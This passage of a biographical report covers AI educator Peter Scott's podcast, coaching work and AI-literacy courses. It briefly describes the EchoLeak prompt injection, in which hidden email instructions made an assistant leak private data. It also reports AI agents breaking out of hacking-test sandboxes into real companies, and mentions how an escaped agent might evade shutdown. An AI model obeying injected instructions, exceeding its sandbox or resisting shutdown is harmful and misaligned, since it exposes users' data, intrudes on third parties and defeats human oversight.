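The reading list for the episode includes EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions. When that person later asked the assistant a question, it might read the email while looking for relevant material, follow the instructions and leak private data, without the user clicking on anything. Other items cover Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data in political campaigns, and a protest accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise. The list belongs to all three men, so it is a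 guide to what they discussed, not to what Scott concluded.

### Existential risk again, August 2026

On 24 August 2026, Scott devoted a 27-minute solo episode of AI and You to AI as an existential risk, the subject of his first AI book. He wrote in the episode notes that the idea was like the Terminator because "it just keeps coming back". He promised some history of the idea and of how attitudes to it had "waxed and waned". He then turned to recent events in which AIs had "escaped their containers" and to the reactions, "or lack thereof", calling it all a "slow-motion train wreck".

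The container in these cases is a sandbox, a computer system closed off from the outside world. AI companies use sandboxes to test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack practice targets inside. The test is safe only if the sandbox is actually closed. That summer an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, reported in *Fragments* that Anthropic then checked its own models and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' data (Fowler, 2026). He compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed the companies for lacking sufficient controls.

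Unauthorised access doesn't show that an AI wanted to get out, though the word "escaped" may suggest it did. A model instructed to attack practice targets could reach a real system while simply carrying on with its task.

None of this is an existential risk in itself. To pose one, an AI would at least have to keep running after people tried to shut it down and be able to do harm on a vast scale. On the first point, the University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026), a post about an analysis by the Center for AI Safety, suggests that an agent outside its sandbox might survive by using various computers on the internet, and raises the question of who would then be liable for the damage. The incidents make loss of control more plausible, but most of the argument that AI could cause extinction still depends on what future systems will be able to do.

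Scott's complaint about the lack of reaction was only partly fair. Fowler mentions "a fair bit of publicity", and lawyers and safety researchers were discussing the incidents within days. Scott may have been thinking of governments, though he doesn't specify in his notes.

Scott ended his notes by asking what people should take away from the train wreck and what they should do about it, and he saved his answers for the episode. Three weeks later he began a two-part interview with Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, about what it means to control an AI or lose control of one. In his introduction, Scott counted the Hugging Face affair among the "notable incidents of losing control".

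They discussed how to detect a loss of control as it happens, and the problems with relying on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the AI does. The framework came from a recent paper by Chiodo, who works in this field. Scott, who had put the word "control" in a book title nine years earlier, wanted a definition of it.

In *Crisis of Control* (2017), he worried about a killer with a home-made virus as well as about AI itself. In the 2026 notes, he worried only about AI. He also had much better evidence by then, because he could point to AI systems that had broken into real companies, whereas in the book he had argued from the direction of technology.

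The evidence casts doubt on his old solution, though, which relied partly on an AI ethical enough to save people from themselves. If the companies can't reliably keep a model inside a test, it is hard to see how anyone could trust a far more powerful one to watch over humanity. Scott doesn't mention such an AI in his notes on the August episode. In 2025, he wrote about schoolchildren as the ones who would save the world.

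He also seems to have changed his mind about speed. In 2017 he said that machines able to program themselves would "transform the world in an instant", which would leave people little time to respond. But people can see a slow-motion train wreck coming and still have time to act, which may be why the lack of reaction bothered him.

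## What has he done as an educator?

Scott began teaching long before he took up AI, and trained programmers in Perl for years. He has since taught professional coaches, adults on university courses and, most recently, schoolteachers and their students. The universities advertise his courses, but almost everything known about the two educational organisations he founded comes from him or his hosts.

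### Next Wave Institute

In October 2022, Lopez Research introduced Scott as the founder of Next Wave Institute, "an international educational organization" that teaches people to understand AI and to thrive through technological disruption. His profile on eSpeakers, a directory of speakers for hire, has almost the same wording.

Scott had a partner, at least in his work with coaches, named Pierre Dussault, a leadership consultant who had spent 18 years in the telecom industry. In choice Magazine's *Episode #20 ~ Futureproofing* (2022), a podcast interview with both men, Scott directs listeners to the institute's website, which the episode notes describe as belonging to them both. They had met about four years earlier, when Dussault contacted Scott after seeing something he had written for another coaching magazine.

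None of these sources gives a founding date, a legal form, or the number of staff or students. The website's .org address isn't evidence that the institute is a charity, because anyone can register one. The word "International" in its name is also weak evidence of a larger organisation. Scott and Dussault lived at opposite ends of Canada and had run workshops for business leaders in Los Angeles, which two people can do without an organisation behind them.

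It is also unclear whether the institute still exists. The eSpeakers profile mentions Scott's 2022 book but not his TEDx talk of February 2023, so he probably wrote the profile between the two. His later biographies for the universities and for an education conference leave the institute out. It may have closed, or he may have stopped mentioning it.

### Training the coaches

Scott and Dussault wanted to reach coaches because they thought the main difficulty with AI would be human. Scott told choice Magazine that people have no instinct for exponential change and tend to notice it only when it is too late to prepare. He said that if grass grew as fast as computers had developed, it would be 10,000 miles high. Coaches already help people examine themselves and change their habits, so he thought nobody was better placed to get businesses ready.

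He exaggerated a little when he said that AI "engines" double in size every three months. At that rate, they would grow 16-fold in a year and about a trillion-fold in ten years, which no technology could sustain. He may have been thinking of OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the computing power used to train the largest models, rather than their size, had been doubling every 3.4 months.

Coaches did not need to learn the technology, in his view. He compared AI to electricity: people don't have to know how electrons reach a light switch, but they do have to know that there is a switch and where to find it. A coach should likewise know what AI can do and how it will affect clients, for instance which jobs it will compete with. (Coaches, he told the presenter, had one of the safer ones.)

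This makes sense for a coach whose client is worried about redundancy. It works less well when the client wants to know whether to trust an AI, because it's obvious when a light switch fails, but a chatbot can sound just as convincing when it is wrong. Scott more or less conceded this later in the interview, when he was asked whether technology would disrupt coaching itself. He described apps whose conversations clients find valuable, and said it took "a subtle understanding of artificial intelligence" to see their limits. A coach would need to learn at least some of the technology to have that understanding.

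The training uses two models, CHANGE and RIPPLE, with each letter standing for a step. CHANGE is for organisations and starts with understanding the disruption, while RIPPLE is for individuals and starts with revealing their fears. Scott and Dussault wanted both because a client who is ready to adapt will get no support from a hostile or indifferent employer. They drew on agile and lean, two ways of organising work, and on Nassim Taleb's idea of the "antifragile", something that gets stronger under stress.

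Scott also described a "ladder of resilience", in which the coach supplies something different at each stage:

| Where the client is | What the coach supplies |
|---|---|
| Unaware of what is coming | Shock |
| Aware of it but paralysed | More awareness |
| Afraid | Motivation |
| Willing to change but not able to | Information |
| Learning | Feedback |
| Mastery | Continual practice, to stay there |

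He said that coaches would recognise all this as what they already do. The new part was the purpose, to help people and companies survive technological disruption.

Scott also told the magazine that AI is "not something to be afraid of" and that fear comes from ignorance. That is hard to reconcile with his ladder, on which people become afraid after they learn what is happening. The ladder seems closer to the truth and to Scott's own case, since he knows far more about AI than most people and in 2026 was calling recent events a slow-motion train wreck.

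By the time of the interview, he and Dussault had presented their ideas to about ten chapters of the International Coaching Federation, usually in 90 minutes. They also offered about 18 hours of training that the federation had accredited as continuing education, which coaches could count toward the 40 hours they need every three years to renew a certificate. Scott said that every chapter had been "incredibly appreciative" and that several had recorded testimonials. This is evidence that coaches liked the talks, but neither man mentioned a study of whether the coaches' clients coped any better with disruption.

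### The university courses

Scott's university teaching has been in continuing studies, which offers courses to the general public. In the January 2021 show notes for his podcast, AI and You, he advertised a live class on AI at the University of Victoria, with a sign-up deadline of 6 February. The class was probably *Artificial Intelligence and You*, a course in the university's catalogue with the same name as his podcast and later book. The catalogue doesn't name the instructor, but the course title matches the link in his notes. The course covered the history of AI, its uses from medicine to self-driving cars, privacy, bias, and its effects on careers.

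He has also taught at Simon Fraser University. According to a biography for the Future of Education Technology Conference, he gives courses on AI literacy there and at Victoria. AI literacy is the knowledge that people without technical training need to use AI and judge what it produces. Simon Fraser's instructor page for him gives no titles or dates for past courses, and in November 2025 it listed no upcoming ones.

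The best account of his teaching is a December 2025 profile by Portia Yip, who works in marketing for the University of Victoria's continuing studies division. The profile is publicity, but it quotes Scott at some length. He told Yip that he started talking about AI in 2012, when he was still writing his Perl blog, which helps to date his change of career.

According to Yip, Scott spent most of his class time for years explaining what AI is, where people encounter it in daily life and what it can't do. Students usually started with huge questions, such as whether God exists, because they "thought [AI] could answer everything". Scott steered them towards something smaller, like a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, and then to practical questions of their own. Yip dates this to before ChatGPT became popular, but few members of the public then had a chatbot that could handle either question,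 so some of it may have happened in the first months afterwards.

Scott's current course is called Using Artificial Intelligence for Your Life and Work. Most students have now tried AI before they arrive. Over several sessions, they look at practical uses, discuss ethics and get "space to experiment". Yip doesn't say how closely Scott supervises the experiments.

The catalogue shows how quickly the subject has moved. The apparently older description of UVic Continuing Studies' *Using Artificial Intelligence for Your Life and Work* mentions ChatGPT and DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator from autumn 2023. By June 2026 UVic had added audio and video generators and agents. The newer description also promises "a free assistant that answers any question", a belief that Scott used to spend his classes correcting.

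Scott's students have used AI to plan a wedding and to build a website for a bowling club. One discovered that it could write knitting patterns, which are a good example of why beginners have to learn to check what AI produces. Suppose she asks for a scarf 40 stitches wide, in a rib of three knit stitches followed by three purl. The AI may produce something that looks like a published pattern, with the right abbreviations and a sensible list of materials. But the rib repeats every six stitches, which leaves four over, so the ribs won't line up if she works every row as written unless she uses 42 stitches instead.

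A good current model would probably detect this, but the student can't be sure that it has. She can check by counting, then tell the AI what is wrong and ask for a corrected version. This is more useful practice than hearing in general terms that AI makes mistakes.

### "Completing a pattern"

Scott says AI makes such mistakes because it is "completing a pattern" when it answers a question, and "not reasoning the way that we do". He told Yip that people feel more competent with AI once they understand this.

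It is a fair short description of how a language model produces text. The model takes the words so far, works out which piece of text is likely to come next, adds one and repeats. A beginner who knows this can see why the wording of a request matters, since it is the start of the pattern, and why a model may invent a book or a court case that sounds real. *4 Tips for Using Artificial Intelligence with Confidence*, UVic Continuing Studies' page for a short video that goes with the course, lists these "hallucinations" among the pitfalls Scott covers.

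The description has become a less adequate guide to what AI can do. Since late 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer and often go back to correct themselves. After the usual training on text, developers train these models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward successful attempts. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have copied the solutions. Models have become much stronger since then.

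These models still produce their answers one piece of text at a time. But to continue a half-finished proof correctly, a model has to find the next step, and it is hard to say why that shouldn't count as reasoning. "Completing a pattern" describes the form of the task but doesn't explain how the model does it.

Research by Anthropic in March 2025 supports both halves of this. Researchers traced the activity inside a Claude model and found that, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first identified Texas and then Austin. It also chose a rhyme for the end of a line of verse before writing the line. This is more than "completing a pattern" suggests to most people. But when the model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in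 schools.

Scott is right that AI doesn't necessarily reason as people do, and his students should be wary of its explanations of itself. But he would mislead them if they concluded that it doesn't reason at all. They might then avoid giving it hard problems it could solve, or decide that something that only completes patterns can't be dangerous, a view Scott plainly doesn't hold.

### Schools and UNESCO's frameworks

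By the end of 2025 Scott was extending his work to high schools, where he wanted to train teachers and students together. According to Yip, the training uses a shared framework based on UNESCO's AI competency standards. Scott had interviewed a co-author of the teachers' version of the standards on his podcast in January 2025.

UNESCO launched two AI competency frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. According to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*, they are meant to help countries teach people about the potential and risks of AI. The students' framework has four parts. The first is a human-centred mindset, which includes students understanding that they have agency in relation to AI. The others are the ethics of AI, its techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Students progress in each from understanding to applying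 to creating, which makes 12 competencies.

The teachers' framework has five parts and 15 competencies. Royal Roads University's *Reflecting on*, a post from one of its courses, lists the parts as a human-centred mindset, ethics, basic knowledge of AI, teaching with AI, and teachers' own professional learning. The first three correspond closely to the first three for students, so a joint class has plenty of shared material. The remaining parts differ, because a student learning to design an AI system has little use for a session on lesson planning.

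Scott's emphasis on agency fits the frameworks well. He told choice Magazine in 2022 that he wanted coaches to leave his talks feeling they had the power to do something about disruption. Training students and teachers together also has a practical advantage, because students have often used the tools more, while teachers are better at judging the results. But it could be uncomfortable if teachers have to reveal how little they know in front of students they will later mark. Scott has not published his combined framework, so it is hard to tell how he deals with this. He doesn't need UNESCO's approval to base a course on its frameworks, and nothing suggests that he has it or claims to.

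### The Centre for AI in Canadian Learning

The Future of Education Technology Conference biography names Scott as founder of the Centre for AI in Canadian Learning. It says he helps schools adapt their rules, curricula and teaching methods to AI, presumably through the Centre, though it doesn't say so. It also doesn't mention Next Wave Institute. The Centre may be the institute's successor, a separate venture, or a new name for work Scott was already doing.

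There is no evidence that the Centre is a national body or a university research centre, as its name might suggest. No website, staff list, list of partner schools or published results have turned up. Yip's profile describes the school training without naming the Centre, so Scott may have founded it after December 2025, or the university may have left it out.

Canada now has a much larger programme with a similar purpose. In September 2026 the federal government started a National AI Literacy Initiative with Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, to offer free training to students, educators, workers and communities (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*, 2026). The initiative has no known connection with Scott's Centre. *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reports that the courses are aimed at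 up to a million college and university students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers. If they reach everyone, the $13 million comes to about $12 each. That will pay for online courses but not for much individual attention, so schools may still want the kind of joint training that Scott offers.
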